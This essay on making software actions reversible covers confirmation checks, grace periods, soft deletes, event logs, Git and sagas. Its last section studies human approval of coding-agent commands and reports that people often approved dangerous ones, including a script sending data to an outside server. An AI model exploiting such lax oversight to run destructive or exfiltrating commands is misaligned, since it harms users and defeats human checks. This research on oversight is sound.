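| Check | Time per session | Errors prevented per 100,000 sessions | Clinicians' time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 2 seconds | 34 | 1.6 hours |
| Box with a forced delay | 4.2 seconds | 78 | 1.5 hours |
| Typing initials, sex and age | 6.6 seconds | 87 | 2.1 hours |

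The delayed box appears to take the least time per error prevented, partly because emergency departments have more errors to prevent. The confidence interval for typing gives 1.7 to 3.0 hours per error prevented, while the range for the click is about 1 to 13 hours because its effect is so uncertain.

Clinicians would otherwise have reversed each of these errors themselves, probably in a minute or two. Spending two hours to prevent one is therefore worthwhile only if the checks also prevent errors that reach patients. If near misses are 100 times as common as those errors, and typing reduces both by the same share, preventing one order from reaching the wrong patient takes about 210 hours of clinicians' time. That is well worth it to stop a lethal drug but not an unnecessary blood test. Only 21% of the orders that clinicians withdrew in Green's study were for medication.

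Some design changes appear to work about as well without taking up clinicians' time. Columbia University describes a newborn intensive care unit that added the mother's first name to babies' temporary names, so that "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds at a pediatric hospital system when the record included the patient's photograph. Neither study was randomized, so the true effects may be smaller, but these changes are worth trying before a hospital requires doctors to type a confirmation.

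The hospital figures also give a rough idea of when to make people type a name before an irreversible deletion. Suppose typing takes 6.6 seconds and stops 41% of errors. If one deletion in 100 is wrong, then by the earlier formula, t/(p·c), typing the name is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 27 minutes. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to about 45 hours. Losing a company's order database would easily waste more time than that, unlike losing a folder of old drafts.

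These thresholds apply only to slips in which someone picks the wrong target. For mistakes, c is close to zero, so the typing is wasted no matter how large the loss is.

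## Are errors noticed in time? Grace periods and delayed execution

Undo helps only if somebody notices the error while the software can still reverse it. The hospital searches can't show how often that happens, because they count only errors that clinicians noticed within ten minutes. Psychologists have studied the question more directly, partly because they doubt that anyone can prevent errors altogether. In *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, James Reason argued that if errors are bound to happen, people need better ways to limit their consequences.

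### How many errors people catch

In a 1984 experiment, Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. The participants noticed 87% of their errors in carrying out a method, which were much like slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which were mistakes (summarized in Alexander, 1998, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*).

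These rates offer a check on the earlier example of 10,000 deletions, which assumed that people notice 90% of errors in time. If six errors in ten are slips, then

d = 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.52 ≈ 0.73

At that rate, undo would cost about 27 hours instead of 10, still far less than the 75.6 hours with a prompt.

Mistakes aren't always much harder to notice than slips and lapses. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) watched 16 people search a database and counted 1,277 errors, of which the participants noticed 86%. In one version of the task, people missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of the mistakes they made through lack of knowledge. In another version, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of these mistakes. A bad plan for searching a database soon produces a strange result, so people had a good chance of noticing these mistakes during the session. But someone who wrongly believes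 that a colleague has archived the contracts may not find out for weeks.

People using computers at work seem to do better still. Zapf et al. (1994) report in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* that office users noticed 96.5% of their errors, more than participants did in two laboratory experiments with word processors. The figure can include only errors the researchers knew about. The computer helped with at most 22% of the detections, and half of the errors were ones that only the user could have recognized. For example, a user who deletes "Client contracts" when she meant to delete the drafts has given a valid command, so only she knows it was a mistake.

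Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer saw nine nurses make 93 medication errors, none of which the nurses noticed. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, while staff filed 36 reports. Nurses updated patients' records from a medication card and didn't compare it with the doctor's original order, so nothing in their routine would have exposed a wrong dose. When a patient did badly, staff attributed it to the illness. More time to undo an error wouldn't have helped, because the nurses had no sign that anything was wrong.

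### What gives an error away

People often recognize a slip from the action itself. Typists, for example, can tell they have hit the wrong key without looking at the screen, whereas a mistake has to show up in its results. In the first version of Rizzo's task, people suddenly recognized 72% of their slips and lapses, but only 15% of their mistakes from lack of knowledge. For 57% of those mistakes, they first became suspicious of an odd result and then worked out what had gone wrong. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) add in their review, *Prospective issues for error detection*, that it often takes an outsider to notice a mistake.

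Outside the laboratory, too, people notice more errors from the outcome than from the action itself. For *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen asked 75 people to keep diaries of their errors. They noticed 39.5% from the outcome and 11.2% from the action, while another person pointed out 15.6%. That share is probably too low, because people couldn't record errors that never came to light.

Alexander studied 245 incidents that pilots had reported to an American safety database. Where the report showed who noticed the error, the person who had made it noticed it in only 24% of cases, another crew member in 19%, and air traffic controllers in 53%. The database leaves out most of the slips that pilots corrected at once, so these figures describe errors that were not corrected within the first few seconds. For such errors, undo has to stay available until the result reaches somebody else, and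 that person must be able to use it or know whom to tell.

### Two ways to create a grace period

A grace period is the time after a command during which someone can still cancel or reverse it. Software can provide one through deferred execution, which delays the action for a set time, or through a soft delete, which hides data immediately and destroys it later.

Gmail's Undo Send works by deferring execution. According to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*, Gmail can't recall a message once it has gone, so it waits a few seconds before sending. Matuschak's *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* lists this as an unusual example of an undoable action, though strictly, clicking "Undo" cancels an action that hasn't happened yet.

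*Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, describes two stages of soft deletion in the company's most popular productivity applications. Deleted items first go to a trash folder. When the user empties it, the application marks the data as deleted and hides it from everyone except authorized staff, who can still restore it. The chapter also describes "lazy deletion", in which the storage system keeps data for up to a few weeks after an application deletes it. This protects against faulty programs as well as careless users.

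Both methods take a command through the same states, but other people see different things.

| State | Delayed email | Soft-deleted shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | She clicks Send, and the recipient sees nothing | She clicks Delete, and the folder disappears for everyone |
| Pending | The recipient still sees nothing | Colleagues can't find the folder, though an administrator can |
| Cancelled | The message reopens as a draft, and the recipient never knows about it | The folder comes back, but a colleague may already have told a client that it's gone |
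| Committed | The recipient has the message, and she can't take it back | The service destroys the data, and colleagues notice no change |

Deferred execution gives more complete protection because, if the sender cancels in time, there are no effects to repair. But it also delays the evidence that might reveal the error. If she sends a contract to the wrong person, he can't write back to ask why until he has received it, and by then she can't cancel. During the grace period, she can rely only on her memory of what she did and what the screen shows.

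Soft deletion has an advantage when someone deletes a folder by mistake, because colleagues who need the folder will look for it and complain while it can still be restored.

### Windows in current use

Published grace periods range from seconds to months. Gmail gives users five seconds by default to cancel an email, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists 10, 20 and 30 seconds as the other choices.

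A company that stores encrypted data with AWS can read it only while the key exists, so deleting one key can make a large amount of data unreadable. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, with 30 as the default, and the customer can cancel at any time until then. Before she schedules the deletion, AWS also shows a warning with the date each key was last used, then asks her to tick a box.

When an AWS customer schedules an encryption key for deletion, the key stops working immediately, but AWS doesn't delete it until a waiting period ends. A soft delete works in much the same way. Any program that needs the key will fail during the waiting period, and the customer can set an alarm for attempts to use it.

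The alarm can miss problems. Some keys come in pairs, and outsiders can copy the public key and use it to encrypt messages. They get no notice that the private key is due for deletion, so they can go on encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read, and the alarm can't detect this. A program that uses a key once a year may not trigger the alarm within 30 days either. AWS advises customers who aren't sure about deleting a key to disable it instead, since they can turn it back on at any time.

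Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays before an application destroys data that users have deleted. Gmail keeps messages in its trash for 30 days. Google has found that people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days, and it sees little reason to keep deleted data longer. However, in a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the most difficult involved software faults that had slowly damaged or deleted data for weeks or months before anyone noticed.

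British banks normally have to carry out a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to wait up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the bank must form its suspicion by the end of the first day and may wait only as long as it needs to decide. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, puts the maximum at four business days.

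The rule targets frauds in which criminals trick people into sending them money. The victims want the payment to go through, so a pause alone would probably save few of them, but the delay gives the bank time to find out something they don't know.

### Choosing a window

To choose a window, a designer needs some idea of how quickly people notice errors. Counts of detected errors don't provide that, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose 100 errors divide as follows:

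- 50 are slips with an obvious result. People notice half of them within ten seconds, half of the remainder in the next ten, and so on.
- 30 come to light when the person next needs the thing she deleted, half of them within a day.
- 20 come to light only through somebody else, half of them within 30 days.

The detection rate for a window of length w is then

d(w) = 0.5·(1 − 2^(−w/10 seconds)) + 0.3·(1 − 2^(−w/1 day)) + 0.2·(1 − 2^(−w/30 days))

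For a one-day window, the first term is almost exactly 0.5, the second is 0.15 and the third is about 0.005, so people notice about 65% of the errors in time.

A grace period also has a cost, which every correct action bears. In the terms of the earlier model, the window is worth having as long as it costs less per action than

p·d(w)·(L − u)

The table uses the earlier values: one action in 100 is wrong (p), a loss wastes an hour (L) and a reversal takes ten seconds (u).

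| Window | Errors noticed in time | Most that the delay may cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25% | 9 seconds of someone's time |
| 1 day | 65% | 24 seconds |
| 30 days | 90% | 32 seconds |

Hardly anyone is worse off if an email arrives ten seconds late. Holding every email for a day would often waste more than 24 seconds of the recipient's time, because he may need the email to get on with his work. The 65% is also too high for email, since many of the later discoveries depend on an effect that deferred execution holds back. A few seconds is therefore about right for ordinary email, even though three-quarters of the errors in this example would still go uncaught. Gmail's default of five seconds would catch only 15%, and its maximum of 30 seconds would catch 44%. The maximum is probably the better choice for anyone who doesn't mind the wait.

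With a soft delete, the folder disappears without a wait, and the main expense is storage. If someone's time is worth $30 an hour, 32 seconds of it is worth about 27 cents, which should pay for keeping most folders for a month. Going from 30 days to 60 raises the detection rate from 90% to 95% but doubles the amount of deleted data in storage at any time, which is probably worth it for contracts. Google warns that long periods become expensive in systems that create and delete a lot of short-lived data, and impractical in systems that promise to destroy users' data promptly.

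A long delay makes more sense if software can pick out the actions most likely to be wrong. Suppose each fraudulent payment is £5,000 and a bank's checks would expose half of them. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, holding every payment saves an average of 25p per payment, which is hardly worth a day's wait. If the bank holds only suspicious payments and one in five of those is fraudulent, it saves an average of £500 per held payment. Some innocent customers will still pay a bill late. The FCA notes that banks don't have to delay any payments under the rules, and that the government wants to keep the effect on legitimate payments small.

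The answers depend heavily on how quickly people are assumed to notice errors. A company can replace this assumption with its own records of how long after each deletion people ask to have something back. But those records stop at the end of the current grace period. If many requests still arrive on day 29 of a 30-day period, people are probably discovering other errors too late.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

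On the morning of January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), written by a lawyer at the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes what happened.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill by phone. The recording says "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also "this is not a drill" |
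| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a live alert to phones, televisions and radios |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, the first sign in the room that it has gone to the public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the alert from being sent again |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
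| 8:45 | A correction goes out over the alert systems |

The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which it also used for tests, and didn't show the text of the message again. The officer clicked "yes". In a written statement, the officer reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believing that the threat was real. Wiley couldn't judge how credible this was because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, but the FCC accepted it in its final report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If the officer did believe the threat was real, the alert was a mistake, and "yes" was the sensible answer. A prompt reading "LIVE ALERT" in red would have helped only if the officer had thought the message was a test.

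Staff knew about the error within two minutes but had no way to reverse it. Cancelling the alert at 8:12 kept the systems from repeating it, but left the message on every phone that had already received it and didn't tell anyone there was no danger. The agency needed a second message to correct the first, and it hadn't prepared one. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss which alert category to use for a correction, then phoned the federal emergency agency to check. If a correction had already been written and approved, they might have sent it by 8:12, when they were using the same software to cancel the alert, and people would have been afraid for about five minutes instead of 38.

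A grace period might not have prevented the false alert in Hawaii. The other officers in the room had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill, but didn't realize their colleague had sent a live warning until the phone sounded. If the software had silently held the message for a minute, they would have had nothing to react to. A loud announcement in the room that a live alert would go out in 20 seconds could have made them shout. In a real attack, that delay would leave everyone in Hawaii 20 seconds less to find shelter, which may be acceptable but isn't trivial.

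The agency decided to require two officers to validate every alert and test, and wrote a template for correcting false alerts. A second officer would probably have stopped this alert, because the others had heard the word "exercise" that the first one missed. If the recording had left out that word, both officers might have approved the alert. The template would still have helped, since it is used after a false alert has gone out. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes the FCC's conclusion that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it.

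### The deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran many of its systems in a "private cloud", a set of machines that Google Cloud managed for it. In May 2024, Google's systems deleted a UniSuper private cloud without warning. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to a form that Google staff had filled in about a year earlier.

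In early 2023, the staff used an internal tool to set up the private cloud and left one field blank. The tool defaulted to a fixed one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. Nobody knew about this default, and the system deleted everything when the year was up.

Google normally notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested. This safeguard covered the usual way of deleting a private cloud, but UniSuper got no notice because it hadn't requested the deletion.

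In effect, the blank field had created a deferred deletion with a grace period of a year. The detection rates above, which imply that people would notice nearly every error in that time, assume that something eventually reveals the error. Here the private cloud worked normally until the day it disappeared, so Google's staff, like Barker's nurses, had plenty of time but no sign that anything was wrong. A message 30 days before the deletion would have helped far more than the other 11 months did.

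The loss was obvious once the deletion took effect, but nobody could simply reverse it. Teams from both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the private cloud. Backups elsewhere in Google's storage survived, and UniSuper also had backup software from another company. TechSpot reports that the fund came back online on May 15 after a full restoration. If the system had switched the machines off and kept them for even a week, UniSuper would presumably have complained within minutes, and Google could have switched them back on.

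Google has since retired the tool, checked its other private clouds for the same fault and corrected the automatic deletion. *Data Integrity*, written by Google engineers before the incident, reports that the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who wrote deletion code for systems they didn't know well, and so bypassed the soft delete that protected ordinary users. It recommends building soft deletion into the storage service itself, so that a new program can't easily avoid it. If someone then left a value blank by mistake, the data would be hidden rather than destroyed, and the customer would have weeks to report the problem and get the data back.

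## How far can software make actions reversible?

A soft delete protects data that a user removes, but not a file they overwrite or a balance they change. To reverse those actions, software has to keep enough information to recover the earlier state. It can store an inverse for each command, a snapshot of the earlier state, or every event since the start, from which it can recompute that state. These methods can produce different results when other changes have been made since the mistake.

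### One account, three kinds of undo

Suppose a customer has $1,000 in her account on Sunday. On Monday a clerk credits her with a $500 deposit that belongs to somebody else. On Tuesday the bank pays 2% interest on the balance, and on Wednesday she withdraws $200 in cash.

| Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | $1,000 |
| Deposit, credited in error | +$500 | $1,500 |
| Interest at 2% | +$30 | $1,530 |
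| Cash withdrawal | −$200 | $1,330 |

On Thursday the clerk notices his error. Without the deposit, the customer would have earned only $20 in interest, so her balance should be $820.

A program that stores inverses keeps each past command with a command that cancels it, such as "subtract $500" for "add $500". The software author Martin Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, points out that this is easy when a command describes a difference. "Set the balance to $1,500" doesn't include the old balance, so the program would have to store that too. Deletions need still more storage. Earwicker, in *Time reversible events*, explains that the record has to include the whole deleted row, with its original ID number, because earlier events refer to that number.

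If the clerk runs only the inverse of the deposit, the balance falls from $1,330 to $830. That is $10 too high, because the customer keeps the interest the bank paid on somebody else's money. To get the right balance, the clerk could run all three inverses, starting with the latest, then recalculate the interest and repeat the withdrawal.

Restoring Sunday's snapshot of the whole account removes the deposit, but also the interest and the withdrawal. The ledger then shows $1,000, although the customer has already taken $200 of it in cash.

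With a full list of events, the program can start from $1,000, leave out the deposit and run the rest again. It adds 2% of $1,000, subtracts $200 and arrives at $820.

| Method | What the program stores | How it removes the deposit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the deposit alone | A canceling command for each command | $1,330 − $500 | $830 |
| Snapshot | A copy of the account from Sunday | Restores the copy | $1,000 |
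| Replay of events | The opening balance and every event | $1,000 + $20 − $200 | $820 |

The inverse fails here because the order of the deposit and the interest matters. If the bank had paid the interest first, the balance after both would have been $1,520 instead of $1,530, and the result is wrong by that same $10. The deposit and the withdrawal give the same total in either order, so mathematicians say that they commute. An inverse can safely remove a command from the middle of a history if the command commutes with everything that came after it.

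Replay works only if the log records "add 2% interest" rather than "add $30". If it recorded only the amount, replaying it would give $830 again. Oskar Dudycz, who writes about systems built on event logs, describes a hotel booking system that charged two guests 98.00 in city tax. It had applied the April rate of 14.00 to all seven nights, but five were in March and cost 9.00 each. Replaying the stored price would repeat the mistake. The correct tax, 73.00, can be worked out from the dates and rates, which reduces the total from 1,526.00 to 1,501.00.

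Some events, however, should stay unchanged in the replay. Suppose the customer had withdrawn $1,200, which she could do only because of the mistaken deposit. A program that treated her withdrawal as a new request would refuse it during replay, since she would have only $1,020. The ledger would then omit cash that the bank had already paid out. In a 2015 article in ACM Queue, the database engineer Pat Helland distinguishes observed facts, such as a debit, from derived facts, such as a balance. By that distinction, the replay has to recompute the interest but keep the withdrawal, and show that she owes the bank $180.

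### Logs that nobody overwrites

An ordinary database replaces an old value with the new one. According to Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern*, the history is then lost unless a separate log records each operation. In event sourcing, the program stores every change as a permanent record and computes the current state from those records. According to Fowler, developers can then discard the current state and rebuild it, find out what the state was on any past date, or correct an old event and recompute everything that followed.

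Replaying years of events would be slow, so programs combine the log with snapshots. In one of Fowler's examples, a system starts each day from an overnight snapshot, and if it crashes in the afternoon, it replays only that day's events.

Keeping one copy and a record of later changes can also save storage. Suppose a 10-gigabyte database changes 100,000 times a day and each change takes up a kilobyte. Thirty full daily copies take up 300 gigabytes, while one copy and a month of changes take up 13. But recovery is slower, because reaching the end of the month from that one copy means replaying three million changes. The difference in storage is smaller in systems that store only the parts of each snapshot that have changed.

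Helland argues that storage is now cheap enough to keep data without ever altering it. Databases already write each change to a log, so he regards the log as the truth and the database as a convenient copy of its latest values. He cites as a precedent the bookkeepers' rule against altering old entries. In *Reversal Adjustment*, Fowler (2006) describes how a company can follow this rule when a customer's electricity use for March was entered as 50 kilowatt-hours instead of 80. The company adds an entry of −50 and another of +80, so the three entries total 80. The bank in the example could correct its ledger in much the same way, by subtracting the $500 and then the $10 of excess interest. Anyone could still find out later why Wednesday's statement showed $1,330.

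Replay becomes dangerous when an event has effects outside the program. If the log contains "pay the supplier $300" and the program runs it again, the supplier gets another $300. Fowler's remedy is to send all outside messages through a gateway that blocks them during a replay. The gateway may also have to store every answer it receives, because a program that looked up an exchange rate on December 5 and replays the event on December 20 needs the December 5 rate.

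Rules also change over time. A program that charged $10 before November 18 and $15 afterwards must still apply the $10 rule when it replays events from October. Fowler admits that many developers find the approach awkward, and says the features that correct past events are very hard to add to a system that wasn't built for them. A company that wants deep undo therefore has to decide on it early, probably before a mistake has caused any loss.

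### What Git can and can't bring back

Git, which developers use to track versions of their files, comes close to Helland's ideal. It saves a project as a series of snapshots called commits. The Universe of Discourse (2022), a programmer's blog, describes a Git repository as an append-only store, in which even the command to "amend" a commit writes a new one and leaves the old one unchanged.

A developer edits files in her working directory, adds the changes she wants to an area called the index, and then commits them. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work. Suppose she makes commits A, B and C, edits a file without committing the change, and then finds an error in B.

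| Command | Effect on the commits | Effect on her uncommitted edit |
|---|---|---|
| `git revert B` | Adds a commit D that reverses B and keeps C | She has to commit it or set it aside first |
| `git reset --soft A` | Moves the branch back to A, so B and C leave the visible history | Kept |
| `git reset A` | The same | Kept, but no longer selected for the next commit |
| `git reset --hard A` | The same | Destroyed |
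| `git reflog` | Lists where she has been, so she can find C and return to it | Can't recover it |

In Git, revert undoes a commit by applying its inverse, while reset returns a branch to an earlier snapshot. Atlassian's *Resetting, checking out & reverting* recommends reset for private branches and revert for branches that other people use, because revert adds to the history.

Git's reflog records every commit the developer has worked from. If she regrets the reset, she can look up C and create a new branch there, which also brings back B. But the reflog can't restore the edit she never committed. Git's *Undoing Things* states that committed work is almost always recoverable and uncommitted work probably isn't. According to Git's *Reset Demystified*, a hard reset is one of very few commands that really destroy data, and it replaces files without checking for changes. Git does check for changes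 when switching to another branch. People can therefore permanently lose work with a command they ran to undo something.

Even work committed to Git may be recoverable for only a limited time. By default, Git removes reflog entries after 90 days, or after 30 if the commit no longer belongs to the branch, and routine cleanup can then delete the commit. Wizard Zines' *the reflog* adds that deleting a branch also deletes its reflog. A developer who can't find a commit in the reflog can still use Git to list every stored commit that nothing points to, then search through those.

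Reverting can also cause problems later. Suppose a team merges a new feature into its main branch, finds a bug and reverts the merge. The feature's developer then fixes the bug and merges again. Arch Linux's *git-revert* warns that the later merge brings in only the commits made since the first one. The team gets the fix without the feature because Git treats the revert as a permanent rejection of the original changes, even though the team meant only to postpone them.

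### Undoing one change without erasing later work

Documents have the same problem as the bank account. Suppose a woman accidentally deletes the payment clause from a shared contract on Tuesday, and a colleague adds the delivery dates on Wednesday. If she then restores Monday's version, she recovers the clause but also erases the delivery dates.

She needs selective undo, which reverses one action and keeps the later ones. Teitelman's 1972 system could do this for a programmer working alone. It works easily in the contract as long as the clause and the dates are in different places. If her colleague has rewritten the paragraph that contained the clause, the software can't determine where to put it back, and somebody has to decide.

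A conflict the software can't detect is worse. Her colleague might have noticed the missing clause and written, on another page, that the parties would agree payment terms later. Restoring the clause wouldn't overlap with that edit, but the contract would then contradict itself.

Programs built on event logs can undo an action by leaving out its event when they rebuild the state. In the forum thread *Revert the domain model to a previous state*, a developer describes marking a command as reverted and filtering out its events. The program has to read the whole history, which is practical there because the histories are never very long. But a later event may depend on the missing one. If a program leaves out "create folder", for example, it has nowhere to put a file added to that folder the next day.

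Work done after a mistake also weakens the earlier cost model's assumption that every reversal has the same cost, u. Suppose the payment clause would take an hour to rewrite, and colleagues put an hour a day into the contract. Restoring a copy from ten days ago would discard ten hours of their work to save one hour of rewriting. A long grace period helps people notice more errors, but if the only remedy is to restore a full snapshot, the extra time becomes less useful with each day that others keep working.

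### An email system that could rewind

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an ambitious attempt to let people who run email servers undo mistakes without losing later work. It addresses problems such as a badly configured spam filter. If an operator finds on Wednesday that a filter she installed on Monday has been discarding good mail, correcting the filter won't recover that mail, and restoring Sunday's backup would lose everything that has happened since.

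Their system let the operator rewind, repair and replay. It first restored the server's entire storage to a snapshot from before the error. She then made any repairs she wanted, such as correcting the filter. Finally, the system reran every delivery and user action on the repaired server, so that the good mail arrived.

To make this possible, a separate program recorded each request before the mail server handled it. It stored what the user wanted, such as deleting a certain message, rather than what the server did, which might have been wrong. This is like logging "add 2% interest" instead of "add $30". Brown and Patterson used snapshots for the rewind because restoring one removes any damage, even damage that nobody understands.

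After a repair, however, the corrected filter might remove a message that a user had already read. The system compared what she had originally seen with what the replay produced, and if a message had changed or disappeared, it put a note in her mailbox to apologize and explain. It added no note for messages that were new to her, since the repair was meant to recover those.

It also had to handle decisions users had made based on what they saw before the repair. If someone had deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changed its text, she might now want to keep it. The system could then cancel the deletion and tell her, and she could delete the message again if she still wanted to. This makes some extra work for users but loses nothing of value.

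If a faulty setting made the server reject a message, the system immediately notified the sender that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying, typically for four hours. An operator who corrected the setting in that time could still deliver the message. Once the sender had received a final rejection, the system left the message out of the replay, because the sender might already have acted on the rejection.

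Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay added to a typical session of reading mail | 484 milliseconds |
| Log for 1,000 users | 0.45 gigabytes a day |
| How long a 120-gigabyte disk could hold the log for 10,000 users | About three weeks |
| Time to rewind | 9 minutes 50 seconds |
| Speed of replay | 1.3 times the rate at which requests first arrived |

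The first three figures are modest, and storage is far cheaper today. Replay was the weak point, because repeating a full day of peak traffic at that speed would take more than 18 hours. During that time, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new mail would wait. Brown and Patterson attributed the slow speed to opening a new connection for every request, and expected large improvements.

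They needed about 25,000 lines of code but barely had to change the mail server. They didn't measure whether the tool helped operators recover from errors. In a later evaluation with human participants, Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) found that the tool made the service more dependable but that some of its behavior needed improvement.

### Sagas and the travel booking

A note of apology in a user's mailbox is a form of compensation, because it makes up for a change that the system can't hide. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) built compensation into the way databases handle long tasks. A long transaction can lock parts of a database and keep many short ones waiting. They split the long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and let other people's transactions run in between.

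Each step has a compensating transaction, as DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* explains. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs the compensations for the steps it has already completed. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website on connecting business software, gives the example of a traveler who has booked a hotel but can't get a matching flight, and so cancels the hotel. With a rental car and some invented prices, the saga might look like this:

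| Step | Action | Compensation | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a hotel for $600 | Cancel the booking | Nothing |
| 2 | Book a car for $200 | Cancel the booking | $20 |
| 3 | Buy a flight for $400 | None, because the ticket is nonrefundable | $400 |

If the flight has sold out, the program cancels the car and then the hotel, and the traveler loses $20. If it had bought the flight first and then found no hotel, he would have lost $400. Steps that can't be compensated should therefore come last, after the others have succeeded. The confirmation prompt should come just before the program buys the flight, when the traveler can see the whole trip and still cancel it for $20, so one prompt there is more useful than a prompt at every step.

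Sagas are weaker than undo in one important respect, because other people can see the unfinished state. If the traveler took the last room, a family that wanted it may have gone to another hotel, and canceling his booking frees the room but doesn't bring them back.

The program also has to keep track of its progress. If it crashes after booking the car, the traveler may try again and book everything twice, a risk raised in *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*. A compensation can also fail, for instance because the hotel's website is down, so the program must be able to repeat it later without canceling somebody else's room.

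Some failures show up only after the saga has finished. Enterprise Integration Patterns mentions an offer letter that is sent successfully but contains the wrong price. Later work on sagas therefore allows compensation after all the steps have finished. The firm that sent the letter can send a corrected offer, but a customer who has accepted the first one may hold the firm to it.

### Where reversal stops

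Brown and Patterson wrote in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, their earlier outline, that it is hard to draw the line between changes a system can recover from and changes it can't. Disclosure is the clearest case of a change it can't recover from. Dudycz notes that deleting a WhatsApp message doesn't help if the recipient has already read it. Software can't make anyone forget the message, but it can stop more people from reading it, which may be worth doing.

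Payments are less clear, because correcting the ledger doesn't always recover the money. *Soft Deletes aren’t Append Only model* describes a clerk who transfers ten times the intended amount and a bank that cancels the transfer with a second transaction. That works while the money is still in the recipient's account. Once the recipient has withdrawn it, the second transaction records a debt that somebody has to collect. After a physical action, such as Gray's example of drilling a hole in metal, a program can restore its record of the part but can't remove the hole.

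Sometimes people want the old state to be gone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data in certain circumstances. A log that nobody may alter makes this difficult. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how much work it takes to remove a large file that a developer added by accident and deleted in the next commit. The developer has to rewrite every commit since the file first appeared, clear the reflog, delete the stored data and ask all collaborators to move their work onto the new history. Copies on the collaborators' computers still contain the file until they make that move.

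Designers can plan for erasure by keeping names and addresses outside the log, or by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and destroying the key on request. Both methods deliberately make erasure irreversible. A confirmation prompt or a short grace period can guard against mistaken erasure, but indefinite undo would defeat the purpose of erasing the data.

Undo also makes programs harder to write. Salon published an estimate in 2000 that a program with undo for every action is usually at least three times as complex as one without. The figure is a rule of thumb, and developers can sometimes add undo around an existing program instead of inside it, as in the email system. But the extra code introduces faults, and a fault in rarely used recovery code may go unnoticed until somebody needs that code. Brown and Patterson reduced this risk by using the same code for replay as for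 everyday requests.

Finally, a command can destroy the means of recovery along with the data. Git keeps the reflog inside the repository's own folder, so anyone who deletes that folder loses both the history and the reflog. On the storage device that Brown and Patterson used, restoring an old snapshot erased all the later ones, so an operator who went back too far could not have returned to a later state. Brown and Patterson avoided this by taking a fresh snapshot before each rewind and copying the old files into place, which is why a rewind took nearly ten minutes instead of eight seconds.

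A copy is a much better safeguard if the account that can delete the original can't delete the copy. UniSuper recovered partly because it had backups that the automatic deletion didn't reach. A developer who pushes her commits to a server gets some of the same protection if her login doesn't let her erase the server's copy.

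## Do people catch an agent's harmful action when asked to approve it?

A coding agent can usually run any command its user could, including a Git hard reset, which destroys uncommitted work. One safeguard is to make the agent ask a person first. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default until August 2026. Anthropic then began giving most of these decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action, partly because people in its own experiment had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Independent experiments have found higher catch rates, but mostly among people who had good reason to expect trouble.

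### Judging a command that somebody else chose

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a web page loads slowly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent can read and search files without asking, because this changes nothing. Before running a command such as `npm run analyze`, it shows her the command and waits for her answer. She can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands.

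Unlike someone confirming her own click, the developer has to work out what the command does, whether the task needs it, and whether the agent's earlier actions have changed its effect. For example, `npm run analyze` runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze", which could measure the page or send the company's data to a stranger.

In a browser game, players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. One command ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The game showed the script just above the prompt, but players still approved the command 64.7% of the time, the game's author reports in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. It was the most often missed of the game's 37 threats.

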